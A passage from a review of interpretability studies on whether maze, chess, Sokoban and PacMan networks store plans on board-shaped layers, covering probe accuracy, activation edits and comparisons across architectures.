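*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a recurrent network whose intermediate predictions for a maze can be drawn on the maze itself. The paper suggests that the network explores several paths at once, then drops those that are blocked or inefficient. Dead-end filling would produce a similar sequence of pictures, at least for the blocked paths. Over time, a path should grow from the start or the goal if the network is exploring it, but shrink from its tip if the network is filling it. Dead-end filling also can't remove a path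 that is open but too long, so if the network does this reliably, it must be doing something more. The paper calls its interpretation a first step and leaves open which algorithm the network uses.

An image generator shows several options even more clearly. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on pictures of chess puzzles to redraw the board with the best move's source square in blue and its landing square in red. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in 20 steps. After the first step, several moves appear as overlapping marks, and by the end only one is left. Taking the strongest marks after the first step gave the right move in 62.5% of puzzles, compared with 56.0% for the finished picture. For Go, the figures were 31.1% and 20.9%.

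The training method is enough to explain the overlap. It penalises squared error, and pure noise contains no clue to the answer, so the best first guess is roughly the average of all the possible answers:

first picture ≈ Σ *p*(*a*) *M*(*a*),

where *M*(*a*) is the board with move *a* drawn on it and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gives that move. Two moves with probabilities of 60 and 40% would leave marks at about 60 and 40% of full strength. The first picture therefore contains the same kind of information as Leela's output probabilities, and doesn't show that the generator has followed either move any further.

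The marks also don't record which source square belongs with which landing square. Suppose the network gives 40% to a move from A to X, 30% to a move from B to Y and 30% to a move from B to Z. The strongest blue mark is on B, with 60%, and the strongest red mark is on X, with 40%. Combining the strongest marks gives a move from B to X, which was not among the three.

### A goal marked on the map

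Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) found a different kind of information stored by location, in work that predates the studies of Leela and the DRC's internals. They studied a convolutional network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to walk through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

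A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. The maze has 25 by 25 squares, so each cell of a channel covers about one and a half squares in each direction and shows the cheese's location only approximately.

To test these channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the top right diverge. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 also often made the agent walk towards the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

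This control was partial, and it was weaker for squares far from the agent's usual path to the top right. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step of walking directly to the chosen square was 0.65 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

A channel can mark the cheese without working out anything about the future, because the cheese is visible in the input, so the mark is not a plan. It doesn't show which squares the agent will cross, or even that the agent will go to the cheese, since the agent sometimes ignores both real cheese and edited marks. An observer who knows the goal can work out the route because these mazes have only one direct route between any two squares, but that information comes from the maze, not from the network's activations.

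In later work on Sokoban, Bush and colleagues edited their agent's activations to mark the path itself, using the method they had used for box routes. They tested this on levels where the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. After the edits, the agent took the long path in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Edits based on random probes had this effect in 28 to 34% of cases, with widely varying results. Unlike Mini and colleagues' edits, which changed the agent's destination, these changed its route to the same destination.

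### Sokoban agents with other designs

Besides their main agent, a DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per step, and a DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once. All three perform nine layers of computation before each action. The fourth agent, a 24-block ResNet, has no memory, so it must plan afresh at every step. All four keep an 8-by-8 grid with 32 numbers per square.

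| Agent | Where probes found the plan most clearly | Did neighbouring squares help? |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | In its only layer | Very little |
| DRC(9,1) | Boxes in layers 6 to 8, agent in layers 8 and 9 | Very little in those layers |
| ResNet | Boxes around block 10, agent around block 16 | Apparently little |

One-square probes were therefore still enough, and in the layers listed for the two DRCs they did much better than probes that read the raw board. The two DRCs were trained for 100 million steps, compared with 250 million for the main agent. The DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Five thinking steps at the start helped the DRC(1,9) solve another 0.8% of medium-difficulty levels and the DRC(9,1) another 5.3%.

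Probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will work. In the DRC(9,1), edits to a box's route succeeded much more often in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers contain the box plan but only layer 6 can change it. In the ResNet, edits worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. The researchers suspect that the first block forms a rough plan and later blocks refine it. An edit in the first block also leaves the network 23 more blocks to complete the new route, which might alone explain the result.

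The ResNet seems to revise its plans over successive blocks, much as the main DRC did over successive ticks. On one level, the probe for the first block shows two boxes going to the same target, and the probes for later blocks show one of them going elsewhere. The ResNet had a working plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels that Bush and colleagues drew for it.

The one-square probes become less accurate again after about block 10 for boxes and block 16 for the agent. The ResNet ends by flattening its grid into one list and choosing a single action, so storing the whole route on the squares may no longer be necessary in the last blocks. Someone who probes only the last block could miss a plan that was easy to read in the middle blocks.

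### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. For 20 turns after eating a "power pill", it can eat the ghosts too. The researchers first looked for the label that had worked for the agent's path in Sokoban, which gives the direction from which the agent will next enter each square, however far in the future. They found little sign of it in the network's activations.

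Bush and colleagues got better results when they limited the label to the next 16 steps. One-square probes could predict which squares the agent would visit, and adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The neighbours helped greatly, however, when the probes also had to predict the direction. The network may store only which squares the agent will visit, in which case the larger probe could infer the direction from the order of neighbouring marks or from other clues. Or it may also store the direction, but spread over several squares. They say they can't tell which explanation is right.

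The difference from Sokoban may come from the game itself. A Sokoban agent can plan to the end of a level because nothing else moves unless the agent moves, while in PacMan the ghosts can make a long plan useless. In the drawings, the PacMan agent often seems to plan as far as a pill or an edible ghost, however many steps away that is, so a fixed limit of 16 steps describes its plans only roughly.

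Bush and colleagues also write that this agent seems to consider several plans in parallel, based on visualizations of the probes' output. The probes were less accurate here than in Sokoban. If the agent might go either way round a ghost, a probe trained to predict its eventual moves could mark squares on both sides simply because it can't predict which way the agent will go. Editing the activations along one of the marked paths could test whether the agent uses them, but the published results for this game include only probes.

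### Recurrence and board-shaped layers

The ResNet and Leela both store plans on squares without recurrence, so recurrence isn't necessary for this. Recurrence gives a network time to improve a plan and lets it keep the plan from one step to the next, but extra layers can also provide that time.

Board-shaped layers seem more important, since every network with clear evidence of a path or later move stored on its squares has one vector per square. But these experiments don't compare two versions of an agent that differ only in this respect. Other chess networks with the same layout may do something similar, but the evidence is thin. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes an attention head that links a valuable piece's square to squares from which an enemy knight would attack it and another piece at once. The knight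 might land on such a square on its next move, but Litman did not look for moves further ahead.

Bush and colleagues tested whether their main Sokoban agent stores its plan by time, with one part for the next action, another for the action after that, and so on. They trained probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a layer's whole grid. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The agent therefore seems to organise its plan by place, although these probes could detect only simple, linear codes.

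A language model has no layer shaped like the board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on grid navigation, then trained a probe on the vectors of a few tokens just before and after the model's reasoning. Any of these vectors can contain information about the whole grid, so the probe also needed a square's coordinates as input to predict what was there. It predicted the current contents of squares, not a route across them, and located the agent and the goal less accurately as the grid grew.

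Some networks attend to squares in turn without storing a plan on them. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) argues that mazes can be easy for a network whose output has the shape of the maze, because it only has to make a yes-or-no choice for each pixel, so the paper requires its network to output a list of moves. In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a successor completely solved 61.6% of unseen 39-by-39 mazes, compared with 37.4% for the earlier design. As the successor works out the moves, its attention moves along a path through the image. An observer can see the route, but only by tracking the attention over many internal steps.

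A network with a separate vector for each place does not necessarily store a plan in those vectors. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined a transformer that learns to find a reward in gridworlds and branching mazes from earlier experience in its context, which includes tokens for places it has visited. Planning a path should require information about the places between the agent and the reward. But when the researchers blocked the transformer's attention to those places as it chose an action, its prediction error did not change. They concluded that it does not rely on path planning for either task.
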